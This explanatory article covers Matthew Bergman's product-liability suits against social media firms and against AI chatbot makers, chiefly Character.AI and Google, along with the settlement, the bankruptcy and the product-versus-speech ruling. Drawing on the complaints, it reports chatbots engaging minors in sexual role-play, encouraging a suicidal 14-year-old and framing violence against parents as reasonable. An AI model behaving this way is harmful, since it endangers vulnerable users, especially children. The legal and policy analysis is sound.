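# Matthew Bergman's product liability suits against AI chatbot companies

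## Who is Matthew Bergman, and why does he sue technology companies under product liability law?

Matthew P. Bergman is an American trial lawyer in Seattle who sues technology companies on behalf of injured people and their families. In November 2021 he founded the Social Media Victims Law Center (SMVLC), a law firm. Since 2024 he and his colleagues have also sued the makers of AI chatbots. They first sued Character.AI, a service on which users talk with invented characters, together with Google, and later sued OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. They argue that a chatbot is a defective product, like a car with bad brakes, and that its maker should pay for deaths and injuries that families trace to it. No court has found a chatbot company liable in any of these cases. Bergman took the legal theory from his earlier work, mostly on asbestos cases.

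### From asbestos to social media

According to the CV that the Social Media Victims Law Center publishes, Bergman graduated from Lewis & Clark Law School in Oregon in 1989, clerked for a federal appeals judge, and defended companies against asbestos and environmental claims at the firm Heller Ehrman from 1991 to 1995. He later switched to representing plaintiffs, and in 2001 he became a founding partner of Bergman Draper Oslund Udo, a Seattle firm that has represented more than 850 people with mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, and has recovered over $900 million for them.

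Some of those cases concerned when a company is liable for a danger that involves somebody else's material. In 2008 the Washington Supreme Court held, in two cases that Bergman's side lost, that machinery makers had no duty to warn about asbestos insulation that other companies had supplied. In 2012 the same court allowed a claim against a mask manufacturer because the danger arose from cleaning its own product, even though the asbestos dust came from elsewhere. The later dispute over social media is similar, with users' posts in place of asbestos.

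He turned to technology in the autumn of 2021, after Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked internal documents about the company's effects on teenagers. Until then, according to Pirate Wires, he had worked on "exactly zero internet cases". In his *Prepared Written Testimony of Matthew Bergman* (2026), he told the Senate Commerce Committee that the misconduct in those documents made every case he had worked on before "pale by comparison". In an April 2026 interview with Children and Screens, he said he had been "looking to do something a little bit more impactful". He also credited the Surgeon General's report on youth mental health, although the advisory of that name came out in December 2021, a month after his firm opened.

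In January 2022 Bergman's client Tammy Rodriguez, whose 11-year-old daughter had died by suicide, filed what he describes as the first product liability claim against a social media company over an injured child. His firm now represents more than 2,500 clients, according to Lewis & Clark Law School, where he teaches.

Bergman litigates the chatbot cases with Laura Marquez-Garrett, a lawyer at SMVLC, and Meetali Jain, co-counsel from outside the firm. Jain founded and runs Tech Justice Law (formerly the Tech Justice Law Project), which chooses cases for their effect on the law. In The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘Social media on steroids’* (2026), Jain recounted that Megan Garcia, who later became the first plaintiff against Character.AI, contacted her in May 2024. About 250 people have since approached Jain's organisation about harms they attribute to chatbots. Bergman's firm contributes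 a practice built to handle thousands of injury claims, which advocacy groups rarely have.

### The law of defective products

Product liability is the law that makes manufacturers and sellers pay for injuries their defective products cause. One common claim is design defect, which means that the product's design is flawed, so every copy has the flaw. Courts usually ask whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect, or whether the maker could have chosen a safer design at reasonable cost. Another common claim is failure to warn, which means that the maker did not tell users about a danger it knew or should have known about. Either claim can rest on negligence, which requires the injured person to prove that the maker was careless, or on strict liability, which requires proof only of the defect and the injury it caused.

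Strict liability is fairly new, and Bergman's argument draws on its history. In 1842 an English court rejected the claim of a coachman lamed for life by a defective mail coach, because he had no contract with its maker. American courts applied this rule, the privity doctrine, for some seventy years. In 1916 Benjamin Cardozo, writing for New York's highest court, let a motorist sue Buick over a collapsed wheel even though he had bought the car from a dealer. Injured people still had to prove that the manufacturer had been careless, which was very hard to do from outside the factory. Justice Roger Traynor of California proposed dropping that requirement in 1944, in the case of a waitress injured when a Coca-Cola bottle broke in her hand. He reasoned that the bottler, unlike the waitress, could anticipate such hazards and spread the cost of injuries across its customers. His court adopted strict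 liability in 1963.

In *Assaulting the Citadel of Section 230 Immunity*, Bergman (2023) retells this history because he regards Section 230 as the privity doctrine of the internet. Section 230 is a 1996 US law that bars treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provides. If a user posts a libel, the victim can sue the user but not the site. Courts read the law broadly and dismissed suits against a site that carried sex-trafficking adverts, another that connected drug dealers with buyers, and networks that hosted messages from terrorist groups. Most such cases ended on a motion to dismiss, which argues that the complaint states no valid claim even if its facts are true, before the plaintiffs could see a company's internal documents.

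### How the social media cases got past Section 230

The model was *Lemmon v. Snap*, which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, decided in May 2021. Parents had sued the maker of Snapchat after their children died in a car crash. The app had a filter that displayed a user's speed on a photo or video. It also gave out trophies without explaining how to earn them, and many users suspected that they would get one for recording a speed of 100 miles per hour. The trial judge dismissed the suit under Section 230.

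The appeals court reversed and let the suit proceed. As Crew Janci's *Overcoming Section 230 Immunity* sets out, Section 230 blocks a claim only if the defendant is an online service, the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker, and the information at issue comes from someone else. Snap was plainly an online service. But the parents accused it of breaching a manufacturer's duty to design a reasonably safe product, and it could have met that duty by changing the filter, without removing or editing anyone's posts. Snap had also created the filter and the trophies itself. The court did not decide whether the filter was defective or had caused the crash.

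Bergman told the senators that he "charted a very narrow legal theory" from the decision. Carrie Goldberg, a New York lawyer, had already brought a product liability claim against the dating app Grindr in 2017 and lost on Section 230. Bloomberg Government's *Tech's Online Content Shield Dented by Product Liability Claims* names her among the pioneers. After *Lemmon*, Bergman's firm and others applied the idea to infinite scrolling, autoplay, night-time notifications and weak age checks.

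Snapchat's "streaks" are the clearest example of the theory. A streak counts the consecutive days on which two users have sent each other pictures, whatever the pictures show, so if a child loses sleep to keep one going, the design is the cause. The theory is much harder to apply to recommendation systems, because the injury usually comes through what other people posted. One of Bergman's clients alleges that Instagram steered her, from the age of 11, towards material that promoted eating disorders. Meta can answer that choosing which posts to show is what publishers do. The Fourth Circuit accepted that reasoning in *M.P. v. Meta*, comparing Facebook with a newspaper that puts engaging stories first.

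Judges handling the mass litigation ruled differently on the product liability claims. One California court was managing hundreds of federal suits together. The plaintiffs in those suits pleaded features as separate defects, according to Midpage's summary, and in 2023 the judge considered each one individually. She allowed claims about poor parental controls and age checks, but held that Section 230 blocked design claims against the recommendation algorithms. The judge in charge of the parallel state cases in Los Angeles dismissed all the product liability claims. The law firm Benesch quotes her comparing them to fitting "a four-dimensional peg into a three-dimensional hole". She let the negligence claims proceed.

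### The verdict and the settlement of 2026

The Los Angeles ruling shaped the first trial. The plaintiff, a young woman whom court papers call K.G.M., said that Instagram and YouTube had addicted her as a child. In March 2026 the jury found Meta and Google liable. Bergman, whose team represented her, told the podcast Crisis Talk that the case depended on design, not content. The verdict was a victory for his approach, but the jury based it on negligence, because strict liability, the central doctrine of his 2023 article, was no longer in the case. The verdict in a test trial also binds only the parties to that trial, though it may affect the settlement value of the other cases.

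The year's other large results came from government lawsuits. New Mexico's attorney general had sued Meta separately, and the Social Media Victims Law Center (SMVLC) called a court's ruling there "one of the biggest blows yet" to the company. In August Meta reached a proposed settlement with the states that would require it to pay up to $17.1 billion and change how Instagram and Facebook work. Attorneys general brought these cases, not SMVLC, which represents families. For that reason, Fund IRL, a coalition that wants payouts from social media suits to go to youth programmes, addresses its spending advice to states and communities. Because a settlement doesn't determine fault, the K.G.M. verdict remains the firmer precedent for Bergman, although it was smaller.

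### Lawsuits as a form of regulation

Bergman's public case for suing begins with the argument that if a company must pay for the injuries its product causes, it will budget for safety and have a reason to look for dangers before a regulator does. He argues in the 2023 article that new statutes do nothing to compensate people already hurt and give companies little lasting incentive to research safer designs.

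The economic argument for strict liability applies only partly to technology companies. Richard Posner, a judge whom Bergman cites, held that strict liability builds a product's hazards into its price, which pushes buyers towards safer goods even if they know nothing of the danger. Social media users pay nothing, and many people use chatbots free of charge, so price can't steer them towards safer products. Liability can still put pressure on the company, depending on how much it has to pay. At its maximum, Meta's proposed settlement comes to about 44 per cent of the $39 billion the company earned in 2021 alone. That is a significant sum for Meta, but it is less clear whether it outweighs the profit from keeping teenagers online for longer.

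His other argument concerns discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant documents. Much of his Senate testimony consists of material obtained this way. In 2018, for example, Snap surveyed 790 users aged 13 to 24 about streaks. It told the Senate that most did not find them a significant source of stress, "but six percent did". Bergman went back to the survey and counted 21 per cent who felt at least moderate stress, and 54 per cent who felt at least a little. Without litigation, the public would have had only Snap's reading of the results. He also described Project MYST, a Meta study begun in 2022 with a planned 4,000 teenagers. By his account, it found no link between parental supervision and whether a child developed what Meta called problematic use, and Meta never published it. Bergman selected these examples as a plaintiff's lawyer. The leak that brought him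 into the field came from a whistleblower rather than a court order, and a company that settles early can keep most of its files private.

Bergman compares technology companies to the asbestos companies he used to sue, and the comparison also applies to tobacco companies. In each case, the companies allegedly reassured the public while internal research pointed to a danger, and people kept using the product for years. He extends the charge to chatbots, which Jain calls "social media on steroids". In his view, they trade in an "intimacy economy" by encouraging users to form emotional bonds with software.

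The comparison between chatbots and asbestos is weak on causation. Mesothelioma is rare and nearly always caused by asbestos, so a lawyer with a diagnosis and a work history has much of a case. Depression and suicide have many causes, and no medical test can show that a chatbot was one of them. In his own article, Bergman quotes the Surgeon General's 2021 advisory that the effect of technology "almost certainly varies from person to person". He also cites researchers who found moderate social media use beneficial to adolescents and heavy use harmful, whereas nobody claims that any amount of asbestos exposure is beneficial. Chatbots are also useful to many people, which favours the companies. But a company can change its chatbot overnight, which favours the plaintiffs, since asbestos manufacturers could not change insulation already in the walls. The comparison therefore gives more support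 to a duty to investigate and warn than to any claim about what caused a particular death.

Asbestos litigation also shows how slow this form of regulation is. Bergman was still representing claimants in an asbestos bankruptcy in 2020. He filed his first social media suit in January 2022, and the first verdict came in March 2026. Chatbot makers replace their models many times in four years. Bergman would reply that Congress has been slower. He reminded the senators that a federal judge had asked them in 2019 to revisit Section 230 and that they had not done so.

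The results are also uneven. As the rulings above show, a claim that survives in California may fail in Virginia. Lawyers in injury cases usually take a share of what they recover and nothing if they lose, which lets a family of modest means sue Meta but also rewards lawyers for signing up as many families as possible. Graham (2026), in *‘You may be entitled to compensation’*, describes a spread of legal adverts after two big awards, some of them on social media itself. SMVLC had marketing help from the start, and CAMG, which interviewed Bergman in *Lawsuits Against Social Media Giants with Matthew Bergman*, worked on its website and publicity campaign. Bergman told the Senate he wanted reforms that would leave "attorneys like me" with nothing to do. The financial incentive exists whatever his motives are, and a better defence of these suits is that a judge and a jury still have to accept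 the evidence.

Jury trials raise another problem, because jurors hear one injured person's story and then judge a design that millions use, most of whom are not in court. When the product carries speech, critics fear that damages awards will act as censorship. *Circumventing Section 230* (Duffield, 2021), from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made that objection before *Lemmon*. FIRE, a free speech group, opposes extending child-safety liability to adults' conversations with AI because, it argues, penalties for the emotional effect of words invite the government to police ideas. Bergman answers that companies can make their products safe without deleting anything, and he urged Congress to leave lawful content alone "no matter how deplorable". That answer is convincing for streaks and autoplay, but less so for chatbots, because the words are the company's own output and a safer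 design will often change them. ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) makes a related criticism of legislators, arguing that rules designed for social media are a bad fit for a very different technology.

### The fight over preemption

Product liability is state law, which Congress can override through preemption. A federal statute that displaced state rules on AI broadly enough could block suits like Bergman's. In June 2025, when the Senate was considering a moratorium on state AI laws, SMVLC joined more than 130 organisations in asking senators to strike it. They warned that even general laws would survive only if they placed no "undue" burden on AI systems, a phrase companies could have used against pending lawsuits. The Senate rejected the moratorium almost unanimously, according to Center for Humane Technology's *CHT's Response to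 President Trump's Executive Order on State AI Preemption*.

Supporters of preemption then tried and failed to add it to the annual defence bill, and in December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a single national standard. Tech Policy Press pointed out that an executive order cannot abolish state laws, and LawAI, a legal research group, expected the best-known state laws to survive the constitutional challenge that seemed most likely. Opponents kept returning to Bergman's criticism of Section 230. In a February 2026 letter that SMVLC did not sign, a coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) told the Senate that preemption would repeat the mistake of Section 230 "at a far larger scale".

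In *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence*, Republican Senator Blackburn argues for a national law and also demands protection for children from chatbots. The White House asked Congress to leave state child-safety rules on chatbots in place, according to MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026), but that would not necessarily protect a lawsuit over an adult's death. Not every bill followed the request. In May, 44 attorneys general opposed the KIDS Act because it would displace state regulation of chatbots, according to the California Attorney General's *Don’t Call It Kids’ Safety if Kids Aren’t Safe* (2026).

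In June Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft Great American AI Act, which WLF (2026), a free-market legal foundation, called the latest attempt to preempt state law. By December Congress had passed none of the three major proposals on frontier AI before it, but their direction had changed. Transformer (December 2026) reported in "The strongest AI bills yet" that all three, including a revised bill from Trahan, would leave stronger state laws in force.

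## What did the suits against Character.AI and Google allege, and what came of them?

Megan Garcia, a lawyer in Orlando, brought the first of Bergman's suits against a chatbot maker in a Florida federal court on 22 October 2024. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February, aged 14. According to Tech Justice Law's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders*, it was the first wrongful death suit against an AI chatbot company. Over the next eleven months, Bergman's firm filed four more suits for five more families. Google and Character.AI agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury had heard any of the allegations.

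### The Garcia complaint

In her *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship, Negligence, Filial Loss of Consortium* (2024), Garcia says her son's decline began in the spring of 2023. She believes he started using Character.AI on 14 April, two weeks after his fourteenth birthday. He talked mostly with characters from *Game of Thrones*. By early summer he had withdrawn to his bedroom and quit the school basketball team. The school cited him six times for being late because he could not wake up. Late in the year he started paying the $9.99 monthly subscription with his snack money. A therapist saw him five times that winter, diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and advised less social media. Neither the therapist nor his parents knew about the chatbots.

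Garcia alleges that several characters engaged in sexual role-play with Sewell although he had mentioned his age in chats. One of them, Daenerys, professed love for him and kept bringing up suicide after he had raised it. When he expressed doubt about going through with it, the character replied, according to Garcia's lawyers' transcription, that this was "not a reason not to go through with it". ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* quotes more of the screenshot, in which the reply begins with "Don't talk that way". Those words make the reply's meaning less clear, but a system built to respond safely would have stopped the role-play.

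His parents took away his phone on 23 February 2024 after trouble at school, and he found it five days later. According to the police report Garcia cites, he exchanged messages with Daenerys just before he died, and the character encouraged him to "come home".

The chats are strong evidence of what the product could generate in a conversation with a 14-year-old. The evidence that they caused his death is weaker, because the claim in the complaint is based largely on the timing of his decline. Users can also edit a character's replies. Some of Sewell's chats are labeled "edited", and Garcia's lawyers could not determine the original text. The company's records might have shown it at a trial.

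Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, and its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. She also sued Google and its parent, Alphabet, though Judge Anne Conway's *Order* notes that she later asked to drop Alphabet. She pleaded design defect and failure to warn under strict liability, and made similar claims in negligence. She also pleaded negligence per se, which treats breaking a safety law as negligence in itself, based on laws against the sexual abuse and solicitation of minors. Her other claims were for wrongful death, survivorship (the claims her son could have brought had he lived), loss of his companionship, unjust enrichment, intentional infliction of emotional distress and breach of Florida's consumer protection law.

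Garcia sought damages and court orders to change the product. Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against Character.AI Over Teen's Suicide* lists the orders, which included limits on using children's data to train models, filters for harmful content, and warnings that the app was unsuitable for minors.

Her lawyers also had to keep Section 230 out of the case. Character.AI's users invent many of its characters, so the company could have argued that the harmful words came from users. In June 2024 a tester for the plaintiff's side opened an account as a 13-year-old and created a character with the instruction that she would never kiss anyone or be sexual. After a few exchanges the character kissed the tester. A second character, instructed never to tell a story, told one when asked. The lawyers argued that users write only a character's opening greeting and that the company's model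 generates everything after it. The testing, which lasted about two hours, supports the narrower point that a user's instructions did not control the output, but it cannot show how often characters ignored them.

### The alleged defects and the company's answers

The broadest alleged defect was anthropomorphic design, meaning choices that make a chatbot seem human. Character.AI displayed the three dots that signal a person typing, and its characters stuttered, wrote "Uhm" and often insisted that they were real people. The company could point to a notice in the app that what characters say is made up. Garcia's lawyers wanted such notices to be more prominent and proposed removing human-sounding voices, expressions of emotion and even the word "I".

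Some of these changes would have been cheap, which helps a design defect claim. But a chatbot that cannot say "I" could hardly role-play a character like Daenerys, so the company could have replied that the plaintiffs wanted a different product, not a safer version of this one. The allegation of sexualised role-play with minors avoids that difficulty, since the company could block such chats for children without changing the rest of the app. Character.AI declined to discuss the litigation with the ABA Journal, but a spokesperson said it had launched a separate model for under-18s that limits sensitive and suggestive content.

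That remedy depends on knowing who is under 18. Garcia alleged that Character.AI did nothing to keep minors off the app, and that app stores rated it suitable for ages 12 and up until about July 2024, when the minimum rose to 17. She also alleged that the company did nothing to get help or alert parents when a child talked of suicide. Around the time she sued, the company announced a pop-up that directs users to a suicide prevention line when they type certain phrases, and it later began notifying teenagers who had spent an hour on the app. Federal rules of evidence generally stop a plaintiff from using such later improvements to prove that the earlier product was defective, but she may be able to use them to prove that a safer design was feasible if the company disputes it.

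### The case against Google and the founders

Character.AI grew out of work at Google. De Freitas led the team behind Meena, an experimental chatbot, and LaMDA, the family of language models that followed it. Shazeer helped invent the transformer, the design behind today's language models. According to Garcia's complaint, which relies here on press reports, Google refused to launch Meena because it did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness. The two men left in November 2021 and released Character.AI to the public the following September.

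The best evidence that the founders knew of the danger is a Google paper on LaMDA that lists both of them as authors. It acknowledges that people bring social expectations to software that behaves like a human, even when they know it is not human. The complaint is weaker on Google's role. Garcia alleged that Google contributed money, staff and technology to Character.AI and so counted as its co-creator. She also alleged that everyone involved understood that the founders had to leave Google to get around its safety rules. Her lawyers made both claims "upon information and belief", the phrase for facts that a plaintiff suspects but cannot yet prove.

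In August 2024 Google licensed Character.AI's models and rehired its founders in a deal reported at $2.7 billion. The price drew attention to Google, but Sewell had died six months earlier, so the deal cannot have contributed to his death. The claim against Google had to rest on what the company did before he died, such as the cloud computing partnership it announced with Character.AI in May 2023.

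Google denied responsibility throughout. Its spokesman José Castañeda told the ABA Journal that the two companies were unrelated and that Google had never helped design or run Character.AI's technology. Another spokesperson said that Google had access to the underlying models but not to Character.AI's products or data. These denials address the claim that Google helped create the product, but they do not fully address the claim of aiding and abetting, which depends on whether Google knew of the wrongdoing and gave substantial help. Judge Conway let that claim proceed in May 2025, and in July Garcia filed an amended complaint with more detail on it, according to MLex (2025), a legal news service.

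### The Texas families and the arbitration clause

Two Texas families sued on 9 December 2024, in a case known as *A.F.* after one of the mothers. Their *Complaint for Strict Liability, Negligence, Violations of Texas' Deceptive Trade Practices Act* (2024) concerns J.F., a 17-year-old boy, and B.R., an 11-year-old girl. J.F.'s parents allege that the chatbots encouraged him to harm himself and turned him against his family and church. They included a screenshot that they say shows a character presenting killing one's parents as a reasonable response to limits on screen time. B.R.'s mother alleges that the product manipulated and abused her daughter.

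The families asked for more than Garcia had. They wanted the court to take Character.AI offline until the company could show it had fixed the defects. They accused Google of aiding and abetting from the outset, and they accused Character.AI of collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. They called its new safety features "illusory and ineffective".

In March 2025, Google and the founders asked the judge to send the dispute to arbitration, a private process without a jury, according to MLex's *Lawsuit against Character.AI in Texas should be sent to arbitration, Google argues* (2025). Character.AI's terms of service required arbitration of "all disputes or claims" between the user and the company, and the defendants argued that this bound the parents too, although they had never signed. The families' lawyers had anticipated this argument. The law generally lets minors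 cancel their contracts, so the complaint cancelled any agreement the two children might have accepted.

The Texas court put the claims on hold during arbitration. On 1 October 2025, Mealey's reported that one family had obtained a partial award from the arbitrator (*Family Cites Arbitration Win In Bid To Lift Stay*, 2025). Later that month, a magistrate judge let the claims of that family's child resume because the arbitrator had found that they fell outside the arbitration clause (Mealey's, *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family's Chatbot Negligence Suit*, 2025). This was a victory because a private hearing would have kept most of the evidence from the public. But it covered only one of the two children, and a company can redraft a clause that proves too narrow.

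### The suits of September 2025

On 16 September, Bergman's firm announced three more cases, brought with McKool Smith, a commercial litigation firm (Social Media Victims Law Center, 2025). Cynthia Peralta and William Montoya sued in Colorado over their daughter Juliana, who died by suicide in November 2023, aged 13. They allege that the chatbots drew her into sexually explicit conversations and never offered help, though she told them several times that she planned to kill herself. She died three months before Sewell, so if the allegations are true, his death was not the first to follow such conversations.

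In New York, the mother of a 15-year-old, "Nina", blocked the app in December 2024 after reading about Sewell. Nina then attempted suicide. She survived, and her family says she has recovered since she stopped using Character.AI. The family can argue that the product had made her dependent on it, but the company could point out that the crisis came when she lost access.

The parents of "T.S.", a 13-year-old in Colorado, had blocked internet and app access with Family Link, Google's parental control software, and vetted every app she requested. In August 2025, they found that she had been using Character.AI anyway. In this batch of suits, the firm targeted Google more directly by alleging that the app's age rating in the Google Play store was fraudulent and misled parents. That claim does not depend on who designed the model.

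### The settlement

The agreement to settle appeared in federal court filings on 7 January 2026, according to Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. It covered suits over injuries to underage users, including two deaths. The parties did not disclose the amount. Moen's survey of court records, *ai chatbot lawsuits* (2026), reports that the settled cases were dismissed in October 2026. A dismissal after a settlement is normally with prejudice, which bars the plaintiffs from filing the same claims again.

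Settling brought the families payment without years of appeals, but it left every disputed fact undecided, including what Google had contributed and what Sewell's unedited chats contained. Because the terms are secret, outsiders can't tell whether the companies paid a large sum because they feared a jury or a modest one to avoid further legal costs.

### What changed for teenagers

Character.AI tightened its rules for minors while the suits were pending, but the lawsuits were not the only pressure on it. The higher age rating came before Garcia sued, while the model for under-18s came afterwards and addressed one of her main complaints. The largest change came on 29 October 2025, six weeks after the three new suits, when the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s from late November. Its explanation mentioned news reports and questions from regulators, but not the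 lawsuits. PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs* reported that Texas's attorney general had opened an investigation that August. The suits probably contributed, since they had generated much of the news coverage, but nobody has shown that they were decisive.

The change did not remove minors from the service. The Kentucky Attorney General, who has also sued the company, objects that under-18s could still use Stories, a feature for setting up scenes between characters, and alleges that some of those scenes were explicit or romantic.

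On 16 September 2025, the day Bergman's firm announced the three new cases, Garcia (2025) told a Senate subcommittee about her son and her lawsuit in *Testimony of Megan Garcia*. The Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) also published a statement from a second mother, who said she had found that Character.AI chatbots had exposed her son to sexual exploitation and manipulation despite parental controls and a ban on social media.

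Garcia also campaigned for California's SB 243, one of the first American laws on companion chatbots, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025. It requires operators to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. When operators know a user is a minor, they must also regularly remind the user that the chatbot is not human and take steps to prevent sexually explicit content. People injured by a violation can sue. These duties closely match the defects Garcia alleged, but New York had already passed a law on companion chatbots that spring. Lawmakers in both parties have since taken up similar bills elsewhere. Garcia's case gave them a well-known example, but it would be hard to show that any of those bills depended on it.

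### The bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells its assets. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. In a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company cited its high costs first, then "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement".

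Character.AI had serious financial problems apart from the families' suits, so it would be wrong to conclude that the suits bankrupted it. In 2024 Garcia's lawyers estimated that the company cost $30 million a month to run and had about 139,000 subscribers paying $9.99 a month each, or less than $1.4 million in total. They predicted that it would wind down once 18 months of funding from Google ran out. By 2025 it was looking for a buyer or new investors. In *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026), Koebler found that it was still spending more cash than it took in when it filed. PYMNTS stressed in *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) that computing costs rise with every conversation. Legal fees and the settlement made the company's finances worse, but outsiders can't say by how much without knowing the settlement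 amount.

Character.AI announced on 2 December that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC had won the auction for its app, brand and AI models with a bid of over $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The bid included $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney will pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims the company holds. Investors had once valued Character.AI at $1 billion.

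The buyer was formed only on 13 November. Dupré (2026) reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the judge made the company reveal who was behind the buyer: Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. Attorneys general from 42 states oppose the sale because of the chat histories involved. They count more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. Character.AI replies that no under-18 accounts or their data will go to the buyer. It can ensure this only to the extent that it knows its users' ages, which Garcia said it had failed to check.

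The sale also matters to families that have not yet sued. In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of existing claims, as far as the law allows. If the court agrees, the chatbots will keep running under a new owner. People injured before the sale would generally have to claim against what is left of the bankrupt company, or against Google and the founders. The court is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

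## Is a chatbot a product, and is what it says protected speech?

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida issued the first ruling to address both questions, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* She let Megan Garcia treat Character.AI as a product for some of her claims, but declined to decide whether the chatbot's output was speech under the First Amendment. The amendment stops the American government from restricting free speech. It also limits private lawsuits, because a court that awards damages for words is part of the government.

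Because Conway was ruling on motions to dismiss, she did not find that the app was defective or that it had caused Sewell Setzer's death.

### A product in some respects

Strict liability applies to products but not to services, and the defendants argued that Character.AI was a service. Florida has no fixed definition of a product. Its courts follow a standard legal text that gives only physical examples, such as a car, a water heater and a chair. Conway noted that courts generally refuse to treat ideas, words and images as products, and that they disagree about whether social media sites are products.

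Conway drew on a Florida case in which a Lyft driver had hit the plaintiff, who blamed the ride-hailing company's app for distracting the driver. The judge in that case treated the app as a product because the claim concerned a flaw in the app and not an idea it expressed. Conway applied the same distinction and held that Character.AI is a product so far as Garcia's claims arise from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

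Garcia's lawyers read the ruling more broadly than Conway worded it. Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025) described the core issue as whether the language model itself is a defective product. Jane Bambauer, a First Amendment scholar, accepts Conway's product ruling in *AI, Free Speech, and Duty* but criticises the rest of the decision. Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, would have held that nothing intangible is ever a product.

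Other courts can still agree with Goldman. OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service" in the San Francisco proceeding that groups the California suits against the company, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). According to the same article, plaintiffs could have difficulty proving a design defect even if ChatGPT counts as a product. Plaintiffs often do this by identifying a safer alternative, but developers may answer that no particular line of programming produced a particular reply. Congress could settle the product question by passing the AI LEAD Act, a bill from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley that would apply product liability law to AI systems.

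### Sorting five allegations

Five of Garcia's allegations show how Conway's distinction works and where it breaks down.

| Allegation | Category | Would a fix change the chatbot's words? |
|---|---|---|
| The app did not confirm users' ages | Design | No |
| It had no tool for reporting problems | Design | No |
| Users could not exclude indecent content | Design | Yes, for users who chose to exclude it |
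| Characters stuttered and wrote "Uhm" | Design | Yes, for everyone |
| A character asked Sewell to "stay faithful" to her | Expression | Yes |

Conway listed the first four as design choices. She treated the sexual conversations and the remarks about suicide as content. The request for faithfulness comes from the same group of chats.

The missing age check and reporting tool fit the design category well because the company could add both without changing any of the chatbot's replies. The content filter is harder to place, since it would have to classify each reply as indecent or not. The stutter is harder still because it consists entirely of text, and producing it is a choice of words, as it is when a novelist gives a character a stutter.

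Conway then made the distinction less clear. She accepted that the conversations may have been what ultimately harmed Sewell, but reasoned that they were "only possible because of the alleged design defects". By that reasoning, a lawyer could describe almost any harmful reply as the result of a design defect. Even the request for faithfulness could count as design, because Garcia could say the defect was the lack of a safeguard to block it.

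Goldman calls the line "illusory" for a similar reason, arguing that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. A month before Conway ruled, a federal judge in Illinois took the same view in *Angelilli v. Activision Blizzard*, a suit over allegedly addictive video games. The plaintiffs argued that the companies could fix the games without changing any content. The judge compared this to saying that a ban on ending chapters with cliffhangers wouldn't change a book's content because it would only move the chapter headings.

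The objection is much weaker against the claim about age checks. Goldman argued that the First Amendment forbids the government to require age checks online, so an app without one can't be defective. But in June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires them on pornographic websites. The decision doesn't settle whether the government can require them for a general chatbot, but it does mean that the First Amendment doesn't forbid all such requirements. Bergman's safest claims are therefore those about who could use the app, since the claims about how its characters talked are more vulnerable to a free speech defence.

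### The defence's precedents

Character.AI argued that the First Amendment barred every claim. In its motion, quoted in AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct When Role Playing Chatbots Allegedly Harm Minors*, the company noted that courts had consistently dismissed suits over allegedly harmful speech, including speech blamed for a minor's suicide. Courthouse News reported that the company relied on cases about Ozzy Osbourne's song "Suicide Solution" and the game Dungeons & Dragons. In the Osbourne case, a California appeals court rejected a claim by the parents of a young man who had killed himself after listening to Osbourne's music. The court held that the lyrics were protected speech because they did not amount to incitement.

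The company relied on its users' right to receive the chatbot's words, without claiming to be the speaker, and Conway allowed this. She compared the company to a beer seller whom the Supreme Court had allowed to challenge a law against selling to young men, even though the rights at stake belonged to the customers.

The company still had to show that the output was speech, and it failed to do so. Conway did not discuss the Osbourne case. She cited decisions on Dungeons & Dragons and video games, but said the defendants had not explained how a chatbot resembles these protected media. In 2011, the Supreme Court protected video games because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue, plot and the player's interaction with a virtual world. Character.AI offers at least characters and dialogue, so the comparison needed less explanation than Conway demanded.

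Conway also drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett about social media moderation. Barrett reasoned that a platform expresses a choice when it writes an algorithm to remove posts that support a particular position, but she wondered whether the same is true when its owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and let the tool decide what is hateful. Conway thought Character.AI's output was closer to the second case and wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that it was speech "at this stage", so the defendants could have raised the issue again once there was evidence. She did not reach the question that decided the Osbourne case, which is whether a family can recover damages for speech that is not incitement.

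### Does the output express anyone's thoughts?

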